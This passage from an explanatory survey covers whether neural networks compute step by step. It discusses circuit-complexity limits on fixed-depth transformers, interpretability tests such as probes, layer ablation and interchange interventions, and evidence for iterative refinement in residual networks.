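A transformer with a fixed number of layers appears unable to track five cups through an arbitrarily long list of swaps. The argument compares transformers with *circuits*, which are networks of simple gates that take bits as input and output bits. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and *majority* gates can solve under two limits. The number of layers must stay fixed as the input gets longer, and the number of gates must grow no faster than some power of the input's length. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Majority gates let a circuit add up a long list of numbers in a few layers, and attention consists mostly of such sums.

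*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) restates and extends the pair's 2023 proof that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0. The proof assumes that each activation has about $\log n$ bits of precision for an input of $n$ tokens, roughly enough to store any token's position. The width may grow with $n$, but no faster than some power of $n$.

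Tracking five cups as they are shuffled is a problem outside TC0 unless TC0 equals NC1, a class that contains it. Most researchers doubt that the two are equal, but nobody has proved that they differ. Graph connectivity, the problem of whether a route leads from one point of a network to another, is also outside TC0 if a similar conjecture holds.

The assumption about precision matters too. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, consider transformers that have no position codes and whose precision stays fixed as inputs grow. Such a transformer is equivalent to an automaton that can never return to a state it has left. It could not indefinitely track one ball moving between two cups, because the ball keeps returning to a cup it has left. Real models have position codes, and their thousands of numbers per position leave plenty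 of room for addresses, so this result applies less closely to them than the TC0 result does.

A small amount of extra depth allows much more step-by-step computation. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ layers are enough to run any finite automaton on $n$ tokens and determine whether it accepts the input. By this formula, 29 layers are enough for 64 tokens, and 77 are enough for 262,144. Suitable weights exist at these depths, but better constructions might need fewer layers.

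The construction also works when one block repeats with the same weights, but then each doubling of the length requires eight layers instead of four. Because the looped version has no weights specific to each pass, it has to compute which positions should combine their results. It must also cancel its own intermediate values in the residual stream, or they would interfere with the next pass.

For graph connectivity, the transformer finds which pairs of points are connected by a path of up to one edge, then two, then four. A path of up to four edges from $i$ to $j$ exists if paths of up to two edges run from $i$ to some halfway point $k$ and from $k$ to $j$. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction tests every halfway point at once, which takes $n^3$ blank tokens of working space for $n$ points. For 128 points, it needs 32 layers and about two million blank tokens. Whether a transformer learns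 an algorithm for connectivity depends on its training examples, according to *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025).

Merrill and Sabharwal also measured how much depth trained transformers need. Their task was to track rearrangements of five objects in sequences of up to 1,024 tokens. For each size of model, they recorded the furthest position at which the best training run was still at least 95% accurate. With the width held at 512, the depth $d$ and this position $n$ approximately followed

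$$d = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8 .$$

Doubling the length therefore took about five more layers, close to the four in the theory. By this formula, 6 layers are enough for about 23 tokens and 24 layers for about 310. Width helped much less. In six-layer models, doubling the width from 512 to 1,024 added only about seven tokens to the length they could handle.

### A limit that needs no conjecture

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a limit without relying on any unproved conjecture. It applies to *decoder-only* transformers, in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, as in today's chatbots. The prompt contains $L$ lookup tables, and the answer from one table determines where to look in the next. Most lookups also need a piece of information from a query at the end of the prompt. Earlier positions have no access to the query,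 so they cannot combine the tables in advance as pointer doubling would.

A very small model can do this task with $L + 1$ layers, but with $L$ layers its size has to grow as some power of the prompt length. Here an extra step requires an extra layer if the model is to stay small. If every position can attend to the whole prompt, about $\log L$ layers are enough, so the result depends on the one-way flow of information as well as on the task.

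It says little about models of realistic size, though. If $H$ is the number of heads, $d$ their dimension and $p$ the precision in bits, the proof rules out $L$ layers only when

$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}} .$$

For two layers the exponent is 1/256. With a prompt of a million tokens, the right-hand side is about 1.06, and $Hdp$ exceeds that in any useful model. Ruling out a two-layer model with $Hdp = 1{,}000$ would require a prompt of $10^{768}$ tokens. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) has a more practical result for a single layer, which cannot reliably compose two functions once the number of possible inputs exceeds the size of the layer. The argument does not extend to several layers.

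### More steps from written reasoning

A language model can also get more serial steps by writing out intermediate reasoning, or *chain of thought*. Each token it writes becomes input for the next run through the layers, so that run can start from the result of the last one. Chen and colleagues show that a small one-layer model can follow $L$ tables in $L$ written steps this way. They cite earlier proofs that transformers with written steps can simulate any algorithm whose running time grows as a power of the input's length. But a written step does less than a layer does. Sanford and colleagues prove that a small one-layer model must write at least $k$ tokens to make $k$ hops, and Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a model that writes only about $\log n$ tokens stays within TC0. The extra serial steps come from what the tokens contain. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth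 Transformers* (2025) shows that blank filler tokens also make a transformer of fixed depth more powerful, but Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem implies that the model stays within TC0 if the number of blanks grows no faster than a power of $n$.

### Problems that may have no shortcut

Doubling works because two hops combine into one pointer and two swaps combine into one rearrangement, and the result takes no more space to store than what went into it. Doubling fails when the state is large. In the cellular automaton Rule 110, eight rules about neighbouring cells turn a row of 0s and 1s into a new row. A row of 100 cells has $2^{100}$ possible states, so a table of what two steps do to every state would be too big to store.

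Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, call a problem *inherently serial* if it can't be solved by circuits whose depth grows only as a power of $\log n$ and whose width grows only as a power of $n$. By this definition, five cups and graph connectivity are parallel problems, even though they are probably outside TC0. Predicting a cell many rows ahead in Rule 110 is inherently serial if any problem solvable in a reasonable time is, which is widely believed but unproved. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues hypothesize that predicting the motion of many colliding bodies, making sequences of decisions and answering mathematical questions are also inherently serial.

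If they are right, no network of fixed depth can solve these problems in general. Repeating layers or writing out reasoning can help, but not every multi-step procedure helps. Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps, stay within TC0 if the network they apply at each step is in TC0. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues prove that this holds even for infinitely many steps.

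These limits concern the hardest cases. As they acknowledge, a parallel method may solve most cases that come up in practice, or give a good enough approximation. A network could therefore do well on ordinary examples of an inherently serial problem without working through them step by step.

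## What evidence would tell a procedure from a set of features?

In a feedforward network with fixed weights, every activation is a function of the input. Supporters of the feature account can therefore object that a counter at 2 is a detector for "two x's so far", and that a pointer to the left cup is a detector for "these swaps lead back to the left cup". Both detect properties of the input, so calling them a counter and a pointer seems to add nothing.

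### Is a counter just another input feature?

One reply is that the objection covers only half of what an activation does. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, distinguish a feature's input side, the value it takes for each input, from its output side, the effect of that value on the output. The compiled sorting program uses the count of smaller numbers as an address. Another network could compute the same count and print it as the answer to "how many of these are smaller than 20?" The two activations would have the same value on every input, but only the sorting program would use that value as an address.

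*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something. The part must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information for its task, and the representation must be able to be wrong. The objection establishes only the first condition. A counter in the network meets the other two if later layers act on its value and make the expected errors when that value is wrong.

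The condition about error, however, depends on how we choose to describe the network. If a supposed counter reads 2 for one particular list of three items, we can say that it miscounts that list, or that it perfectly represents a slightly odder property that differs from the true count there. As Geiger and colleagues acknowledge, the first description requires us to prefer a simpler but less accurate account of the network.

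Another reply is that a bookkeeping value stays the same when the content changes. In the coloured-ball task, the pointer "left" is the same whether the left ball is red or purple. This is useful but weak evidence of a procedure, because feature detectors can also ignore some changes, as a good dog detector ignores the colour of the wall behind the dog. Some bookkeeping values also change with the content, such as a count of x's when the number of x's changes. An experimenter therefore has to say beforehand which changes should affect the value and which should not.

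Reuse across different kinds of content is stronger evidence of a procedure. A pointer should fetch whatever is stored at its address, whether that is a colour, a name or a price. If an activation does this only for colours, it looks more like a feature that represents something about colours. Experiments can measure how far the reuse extends, but they can't determine how much reuse is enough for a value to count as bookkeeping, or how to classify mixed cases. For example, an activation that represents "this text is in French" describes the input and also makes later layers produce French words.

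So part of the dispute is about definitions, since one activation can be both an input feature and a value that a procedure uses to track its progress. Several kinds of experiment can provide evidence about what later layers do with that activation.

### Reading values from the activations

A probe is a small model trained to read a quantity from a layer's activations. One early target was sentence length, which is a count. Barez and colleagues recount that between 2016 and 2019 this work produced a rich catalogue of information present in activations, and they warn that researchers still need to consider what they can conclude from its presence.

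Suppose a probe can read the number of 1s in a list from layer 10. The network may have counted them, but layer 10 may also contain the whole list, in which case a powerful probe can do the counting itself. Keeping the probe simple reduces this risk, as does checking how easily the same probe learns arbitrary labels. Neither precaution shows that a later layer uses the count. A failed probe is also only weak evidence that the count is missing, because the network may store it in a form the probe can't read.

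Probes can also give weak evidence that a network repeats a step. If a probe trained to read a quantity from layer 10 also works on layers 11 and 12, all three layers represent that quantity in the same way, as repetition requires. But the probe would also work if layers 11 and 12 just passed the quantity along unchanged.

The logit lens applies the model's final output layer to an earlier layer, to see what the model would predict there. Predictions that gradually approach the final answer are consistent with iterative refinement, but also with the hypothetical dog-scoring network, whose layers don't depend on one another. The lens also shows only information that already has the form of an output word. A pointer meaning "the second item" doesn't have to have that form, so the lens could show gibberish for thirty layers while the network was following pointers.

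### Skipping, swapping and repeating layers

Skipping a layer shows whether the network can do without it. In a residual network, this removes both the layer's own contribution to the final total and whatever later layers would have computed from that contribution. Only the second effect is relevant to serial dependence. A better experiment hides the layer's contribution from later layers but restores it just before the output. If the answer still gets worse, the later layers needed that contribution. If skipping a layer does no harm, the layer may still normally affect the answer, because other components can sometimes compensate for a missing one.

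If swapping two layers does no harm, that suggests they do similar things, but one may still depend on the other's output. For example, the tent network has ten identical layers, so swapping any two changes nothing, even though each layer works on the output of the one before. A harmful swap means that the layers do different things, but it doesn't show which one depends on the other.

Running a layer twice is more informative, because an extra step affects different procedures differently. An extra step of the square-root method only brings the guess closer to the answer, while an extra step along a chain of pointers goes one hop too far. In the earlier table of eight cells, two hops from cell 1 lead to cell 7, and a third leads to cell 2. If repeating one layer changed the answer from 7 to 2, and made the corresponding change for other starting cells, this would be good evidence that the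 layer follows a pointer. A fall in accuracy alone would not be good evidence, because almost any damage to the network causes one.

Another approach is to leave the network intact and vary the problem. For problems of two, four and eight hops, a network that makes one hop per layer needs two, four and eight layers, while one that uses pointer doubling needs one, two and three. An experimenter can look for the layer where the answer first becomes available and compare it with these predictions. The problems must differ only in the number of steps, since a longer prompt or rarer words might also delay the answer. If the answer always appears at the same layer, the network may not be working step by step, or it may finish the short problems early and hold their answers in a form that the experimenter can't read until later.

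### Exchanging a running total

An interchange intervention directly tests whether a network uses a value. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, the *base* and the *source*, then replaces some of the activations in the base run with the corresponding activations from the source run and lets the base run continue. A hypothesis about the network's algorithm predicts the new output.

Take a network that reads five digits, each 0 or 1, and outputs the number of 1s. The hypothesis is that it keeps a running total.

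- The base is 1, 0, 1, 1 followed by 1. The total is 3 after four digits, and the output is 4.
- The source is 0, 1, 0, 0 followed by 0. The total is 1 after four digits, and the output is 1.

We replace the base run's state after four digits with the source's state but keep the base's last digit. If the state carries a running total, the network should add 1 and 1 and output 2.

The answer 2 is informative because neither run produced it. An exchange with no effect would leave the output at 4, and copying over the source run's finished answer would change it to 1. To get 2, the network has to combine the total from one run with the last digit from the other. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. When they exchanged what they took to be a pointer in a Llama model, the model also gave an answer that matched neither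 run.

The result shows that the state contains the total, but it might contain more. It might hold the entire prefix 0, 1, 0, 0, and later layers might count its 1s together with the last digit, which would also give 2. To distinguish these possibilities, we need a *candidate subspace*, a small set of directions in the activations that seems to hold the total. We can then exchange either the subspace alone or everything outside it.

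| Taken from the source run | Output if later layers use the total in the subspace | Output if they count digits stored elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| The whole prefix state | 2 | 2 |
| Only the candidate subspace | 2 | 4 |
| Everything except the candidate subspace | 4 | 2 |

In the last row, all the stored digits come from the source, but the subspace still holds the base's total of 3. If the output stays at 4, the total determined it. This test produces the same state as putting the base's total into the source's state, which is the test in the row above with the base and source swapped. A subspace that passes one test for every pair of inputs will therefore pass the other.

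Passing both tests still doesn't prove that an earlier layer did any counting. Suppose the state stores the four digits as four separate numbers and the last layer adds them up. Their sum corresponds to a direction in the activations. Exchanging the value along this direction lowers each of the base's numbers by 0.5, to 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. These add up to 1, so the output is again 2. It is correct to conclude from the tests that the last layer uses only the sum, but the sum did not exist as a separate number before that layer.

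Researchers could also test whether the total is a general counter by copying it from a run that counts 1s into a run that counts red balls. If the second run continues from the copied number, the network uses the same counter for both.

### Scoring the exchanges

A single pair of inputs could give the right answer by luck, so researchers test many pairs. The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of pairs for which the network and the hypothesised algorithm give the same output after matching exchanges:

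$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\,y_{\text{net}}(b_n, s_n) = y_{\text{alg}}(b_n, s_n)\,\bigr].$$

$b_n$ and $s_n$ are the base and the source of pair $n$, and $y_{\text{net}}$ is the network's output on the base after the exchange of activations. $y_{\text{alg}}$ is the algorithm's output on the base when the variable in question, such as the running total, is set to its value for the source. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

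The score depends on the choice of pairs. Two random prefixes of four binary digits have the same total in 70 cases out of 256, and in those cases the hypothesis predicts no change. Swapping activations that have no effect on the output would therefore score about 27% in a network that counts correctly. Pairs are informative when the predicted output differs from both original outputs.

*Causal abstraction* is the theory behind this score. Geiger and colleagues write its basic requirement as

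$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm and $i$ is an intervention on the network. The function $\omega$ finds the matching intervention on the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the network's state into the algorithm's variables. We can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention and run the algorithm. Both routes must lead to the same place. This is much more demanding than giving the same answers to ordinary inputs. It still doesn't say where each variable is in the network, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains, so researchers also have to assign each variable its own part of the activations.

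The part of a network that represents a variable in an algorithm is rarely a set of neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that learned to judge whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. No assignment of whole neurons to these two results worked, but a rotation of the activation space revealed them. In general, an invertible function $\phi$, the *alignment map*, converts the activations into new coordinates. The experimenter replaces some of these coordinates with their values from another input and converts back with $\phi^{-1}$. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains $\phi$ so that, after this replacement, the network's output agrees as often as possible with that of the algorithm under the same change.

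### An alignment map can do the network's work

Because DAS searches for agreement, it can find agreement that reveals little about the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, essentially any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs never lead to the same hidden state, that for each possible output, every layer has a hidden state that produces it, and that the algorithm's steps fit into the order of the network's layers.

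If every input has its own hidden state, $\phi$ can identify the input from that state and compute the algorithm's variable itself. After the exchange, $\phi^{-1}$ can return a state that produces the predicted output, even if the network doesn't use the variable at all.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested this on the Pythia language models. Each model had to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the correct completion was the receiver's name. The hypothesised algorithm stores one variable, the order in which the names occur. With a complex non-linear map, the largest model they tested had nearly perfect IIA throughout training, including at the start, when its weights were random. The two smallest models could also be aligned with the algorithm, although they never learned the task.

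A natural response is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the same experiments, linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's actual performance. But they sometimes scored above the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task. Sutter, Minder and colleagues lean towards linear maps here but say they cannot formally justify the intuition.

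An example from Geiger and colleagues shows why this restriction matters for serial dependence. One circuit compares the first pair of objects, compares the second pair, and then checks whether the two results agree. Another computes the final answer directly from all four objects. It also compares the first pair but doesn't use the result. The answer and the first comparison together determine what the second comparison would have been, so an invertible relabelling can turn the second circuit into the first and make it appear to work in two stages. The relabelling isn't linear, so a search limited to rotations would not find it.

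The restriction can also cause a search to miss a variable, because a network may store it non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. A vector's direction recorded the symbol, and its magnitude recorded the position. The program account predicts values like position, but a search for a separate position direction would have failed. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly.

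Another check is to test the map on new inputs. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained the non-linear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its IIA was low. The map had fitted the training names instead of a variable that worked for names in general. This test suits bookkeeping values particularly well, because a real pointer should work for content that was not in the map's training data.

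### When a linear subspace misleads

Even a linear map can give perfect results for a value that the network never uses. Suppose the five-digit network does count stored digits at the end, but also has a number $u$ that always equals the total but that later layers don't use, and a number $v$ that is 0 on every normal input. If $v$ were not 0, the last layer would add $2v$ to its answer.

For the earlier pair, the base has $(u, v) = (3, 0)$ and the source has $(1, 0)$. Exchanging $u$ or $v$ alone does not change the output. Exchanging the direction halfway between them changes the base's values to $(2, -1)$, and the output becomes $4 - 2 = 2$, as predicted for a running total. The output matches the prediction for every pair, so the IIA is 100%. The test that exchanges everything outside this direction also passes, because it is the same test with base and source swapped.

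Makelov and colleagues described this kind of "interpretability illusion" in 2024. Wu and colleagues, who include some of the developers of DAS, replied that a real representation can lie partly in directions that later layers ignore, so an explanation that uses such directions is not necessarily false. Sutter, Yao and colleagues extend the problem to what they call *parasite features*. A parasite feature links a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output, and both directions may have real uses elsewhere in the model. The same researchers prove that linear maps can create such links when the inputs form tight enough clusters, and that rotations can too under stricter conditions.

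Researchers tested a rule that no competent English speaker follows, in which a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine subject takes "are". They still found a subspace in a Pythia model through which the subject's gender controlled the verb.

A more plausible case is the carry in addition, which looks like a bookkeeping value. In 27 + 64, the units add up to 11, so a 1 carries over to the tens. In 18 + 11, nothing carries. If a model stores the carry as a separate value, moving that value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. In Llama-3.1-8B, rotations failed to find such a value. A map that also allowed a linear transformation of two coordinates did find one, and exchanging it had strong effects. But adding hardly depended on those two dimensions. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues deleted them, the model still got 98.8% of the sums right, compared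 with 99.1% before.

Deletion also exposes the invented example, because the five-digit network counts as before when both $u$ and $v$ are set to 0. So a value should pass two tests besides the exchange. Removing it should damage performance, and keeping it while removing everything else at that point in the network should preserve performance. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looks for subspaces that pass both.

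The removal test can wrongly reject a value that the network stores more than once. Schiffman trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 53. After prolonged training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the subspace that had to be removed to reduce accuracy to chance was much larger, but the number of dimensions sufficient for the task was about the same. The models had spread the computation over many equivalent copies. A small drop in accuracy after a deletion, as in the addition case, is therefore strong but not conclusive evidence that the network doesn't use a value.

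### One network, several explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network small enough to check nearly every explanation. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average. They also took two different algorithms and searched for parts of the network that could implement them. Both algorithms matched the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), in 159 ways altogether.

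The problem got worse in larger networks, though these were still tiny by modern standards. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, apparently up to about four gates, but not to one. Preferring simpler explanations didn't narrow them to one either. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that even if everyone agrees on the algorithm, the mapping between algorithm and network isn't unique.

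Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses, one of which is to accept any explanation that predicts and controls the network's behaviour well, even if it is not the only one. If uniqueness matters, a stricter standard could require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They acknowledge that large language models may behave differently from toy networks, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should have to show why.

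Non-uniqueness weakens some claims about a procedure more than others. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". These have different intermediate results, so a claim that the network uses one of them is insecure. But both need intermediate results, as does every other way of building XOR from AND, OR and NOT gates. So a claim that later steps depend on earlier ones can hold even when we don't know which algorithm the network uses.

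Schiffman applies similar reasoning to separate training runs. Three transformers learned to predict the same random process from different starting weights and ended with almost entirely different weights. In each, a three-dimensional subspace of one 64-dimensional layer was enough for the task. These subspaces pointed in very different directions but held nearly the same information, and the way that information changed from step to step matched the process that generated the data. Parts of an explanation that recur across runs are less likely to be accidents of one network, though a test could in principle give the same wrong result on every copy of a network.

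The tests differ in which of the three claims they can support:

| Test | Repetition | Serial dependence | Bookkeeping values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Weak support if one probe works at several layers | No support | Shows that a value is readable, not that it steers anything |
| Logit lens | Weak support if predictions improve gradually | No support | Misses values that don't have the form of output words |
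| Skipping a layer | No support | Support only if hiding its result from later layers harms the answer | No support |
| Swapping layers | Support if the swap is harmless | Undecided, whether or not the swap does harm | No support |
| Repeating a layer | Support if it performs exactly one extra step | Support if that step starts from the previous result | Support for a pointer if the answer moves one hop too far |
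| Giving problems with more steps | Support if equal steps take equal numbers of layers | Support if each intermediate result appears in turn | No support |
| Exchanging the whole state | No support | Little, since all later layers receive the state | Shows that the state carries the value, perhaps among much else |
| Exchanging a subspace, then removing it | Support if the same exchange works at several layers | Strong support if an earlier layer computed the value | Strong support if the value also works with new content |

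## Do successive layers refine the same estimate?

Most blocks of a trained residual image classifier make small changes to a representation that earlier layers have formed. Researchers first proposed in 2016 that these changes refine an estimate, and later extended the idea to language models and other transformers. The idea fits many of the measurements, but some of them would come out the same in a network whose layers only add separate contributions to a total.

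### Removing and reordering blocks

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, ran the removal and shuffling experiments on VGG and ResNets. Their main ResNet had 110 layers in 54 *blocks*, where a block is a few layers with one residual connection around them. Removing a block means replacing $y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1})$ with $y_i = y_{i-1}$, so the next block still receives a usable input. VGG has no residual connections, and removing any of its layers made it fail.

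As Veit and colleagues removed more blocks from the ResNet, its error rose smoothly. With 10 of the 54 blocks missing, the error was around 20%, compared with about 6% for the complete network and 90% for guessing. They call this a slight drop in performance, although the error had roughly tripled. Removing 20 blocks did severe damage, so although the network worked well without almost any single block, it depended on having most of them.

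### An ensemble of short paths

Veit and colleagues explain this tolerance by writing out the network's formula. For two blocks,

$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\bigl(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\bigr).$$

With two residual blocks, information can take four paths from input to output: through neither block, the first only, the second only, or both. Each further block doubles the number of paths, so 54 blocks give $2^{54}$. Removing a block closes half of them, whereas removing a layer from VGG closes its only path. In this reading, a ResNet behaves like an *ensemble*, a group of largely independent networks that contribute to a joint answer.

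The paths are not really separate networks, though. The second block receives the sum $y_0 + f_1(y_0)$, and because $f_2$ is nonlinear, its output doesn't split into one part for each path. The formula therefore allows the second block to depend on the first.

Veit and colleagues also measured the gradient, which determines how training changes each weight. Almost all of it came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of all paths. They then trained a network with just 23 randomly chosen blocks active at a time. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% after ordinary training, so long paths were unnecessary for training. These results don't show how many dependent steps a finished network takes, because the gradient concerns changes to the weights.

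*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) gives more direct evidence that the task needs little serial depth. It describes a 14-layer network with ten residual functions side by side in each block and about as many weights as a 110-layer ResNet. The 14-layer network had an error of 6.42%, compared with 6.37% and 6.61% for two versions of the 110-layer ResNet. An 8-layer multi-residual network did worse, at 7.37%.

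### Several estimates of one feature

Greff and colleagues point out that the ensemble reading does not explain how a block can still work when removing the previous block changes its input. They answer that neighbouring blocks estimate the same features, so the block receives a slightly worse version of its usual input. This applies within a *stage*, a run of blocks whose representations all have the same size.

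Let $A_i$ be the value towards which feature $i$ converges in a stage, and $a_i^k$ its value after block $k$. Greff and colleagues require each block to be right on average over the inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}[a_i^k - A_i] = 0 .$$

Suppose the final values of a feature are 6 for one picture and 2 for another. If the first block estimates 8 and 0, its errors are +2 and −2, which average zero. If the second block estimates 7 and 1, its errors also average zero but are smaller.

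The residual form follows from this condition. Subtracting the condition for block $k-1$ from the condition for block $k$ gives $\mathbb{E}[a_i^k - a_i^{k-1}] = 0$. A residual block adds a change to the old value, $a_i^k = a_i^{k-1} + F_i$, so the change must average zero, $\mathbb{E}[F_i] = 0$. A block whose additions average zero therefore keeps the estimate right on average.

Greff and colleagues tested the condition on a 50-layer ResNet with 5,000 ImageNet photographs. In the first three of its four stages, the average error was close to zero, and in each stage the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. The fourth stage, which has three blocks, did not meet the condition because its blocks seemed to underestimate the final values. They thought this probably indicated a weak link in the architecture, but it could also mean that the last stage does something other than refinement.

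The match in the first three stages is weaker evidence of refinement than it seems, because a network can pass both parts of the test even if no layer uses another layer's result. In the hypothetical dog-scoring network, each layer adds a score for its own patch of the photograph. If the scores average zero, the running total after any layer equals the final total on average, and the spread of the difference shrinks with each layer because fewer scores remain to be added.

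Images of what individual filters respond to are closer to evidence of refinement. Greff and colleagues reproduce an example from Chu and others, who followed one filter through the three blocks of a ResNet's first stage. Of the nine image patches that activated it most in the first block, six were shiny highlights and three were light sources. In later blocks, eight of the nine were highlights. The filter still detected much the same thing, but it became more selective by using more of the surrounding image.

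Some tasks call for replacing features instead of adjusting them. Greff and colleagues compared several kinds of layer inside a language model that builds words from characters. They measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. Plain layers gave 92.6 and residual layers 91.3. Highway layers gave 79.1. A highway layer computes

$$y = T\,H(x) + (1 - T)\,x,$$

where the gate $T$ is between 0 and 1 and depends on the input, so the layer can keep one feature and overwrite another. Refinement can use such a gate too. If the errors of the old estimate have a variance of 4 and those of the new one have an independent variance of 1, the best mixture has $T = 0.8$, and its variance is 0.8. But Greff and colleagues think the advantage in this task came from replacing some features completely, depending on others such as the type of word.

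### Blocks as gradient steps

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave refinement a more exact meaning. The *loss* $\mathcal{L}$ is the measure of error that training reduces. If a block makes only a small change $F(h)$ to the activations $h$, then

$$\mathcal{L}(h + F(h)) \approx \mathcal{L}(h) + F(h) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h} .$$

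The gradient $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial h$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If it is (2, −1) and the block adds (−0.1, 0.1), the product is −0.3, so the loss falls by about 0.3. Expanding the loss in the same way at every later block gives

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L-1} F_j(h_j) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j} .$$

Training lowers the left side, so it favours blocks that make the terms on the right negative. Each block then resembles a step of gradient descent, the method used to train the weights, but applied to the activations. The resemblance can only be rough, because the true gradient depends on the correct answer, which the network does not receive.

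Jastrzębski and colleagues checked this by measuring the cosine between each block's output and the gradient, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. The cosine was negative throughout four ResNet designs, and more so in the higher blocks. For the last block of a 110-layer network it was about −0.1. This alignment is weak but unlikely to be accidental, because the last stage has 4,096 activations and random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of only about ±0.016. However, it doesn't show that blocks build on one another. Useful scores in the dog-scoring network also move the total towards the right answer, so their cosines would be negative too.

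Some blocks made large changes. In designs with no separate layers for changing the number of features, the first block's output was up to twice as large as its input, and removing that block severely hurt performance. The effect was much weaker in the 110-layer network, where extra layers between the stages transform the representation. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that ResNets build new representations in the early blocks or between stages, and refine them in the later blocks.

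### Using one block many times

If the last block refines an estimate, running it again should bring the estimate closer to its target. Jastrzębski and colleagues ran the last block of a trained 110-layer ResNet for 20 extra steps. The activations grew out of control until the researchers scaled the block's output. With scaling, the loss on the training pictures fell from 0.0012 to 0.001. Accuracy also rose from 43% to 53%, or by about five pictures, on the roughly 51 borderline test pictures where a small change in probability would flip the answer. But the loss on the whole test set got worse. The extra steps hardly improved the answers, though they did not ruin them as extra hops along a chain of pointers would.

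Making several blocks share the same weights is a stricter test of repetition. *Going in circles is the way forward* (van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020) reports Liao and Poggio's finding that ResNets with shared weights performed about as well as ordinary ones. Jastrzębski and colleagues could not confirm this for deep networks. In each stage of a 110-layer ResNet, they shared weights among all but the first few blocks. The network did worse on new images than an ordinary 38-layer network with a similar number of weights. They note that Liao and Poggio had compared shallow ResNets with shared networks that had more blocks.

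Repeatedly applying the same weights made the activations explode at the start of training. Jastrzębski and colleagues reduced the problem by giving each pass its own settings for *batch normalisation*, the step that rescales activations. The shared network then had an error of 6.62%, compared with 6.99% for the 38-layer network and 6.13% for an ordinary 110-layer network with three times as many weights. Repeating a block therefore recovered part of the benefit of depth, although the passes were not identical because each had its own rescaling.

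### What refinement changes in the feature account

Greff and colleagues' proposal changes the feature account without refuting it. The first stage of a ResNet may still represent simple shapes and the last stage complex ones, but each level of abstraction corresponds to a stage, which may contain many layers, rather than to a single layer. Greff and colleagues point out that this agrees with the *Deep Learning* textbook, in which computing a concept can take many more steps than there are levels of concepts.

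Refinement, like the square-root method, needs neither counters nor pointers. The removal experiments are also evidence that the blocks in these classifiers don't each make one hop along a chain of pointers. If they did, removing any block would leave the network one hop short on nearly every picture, but removing a single block barely changed the error. A few blocks could still use pointers, or the network could store the same pointer several times.

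### Predictions inside language models

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) introduced the *tuned lens*, a method for language models, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) notes that the method drew on work from 2016 by Alain and Bengio, who used linear probes to extract predictions from the intermediate layers of ResNet image classifiers.

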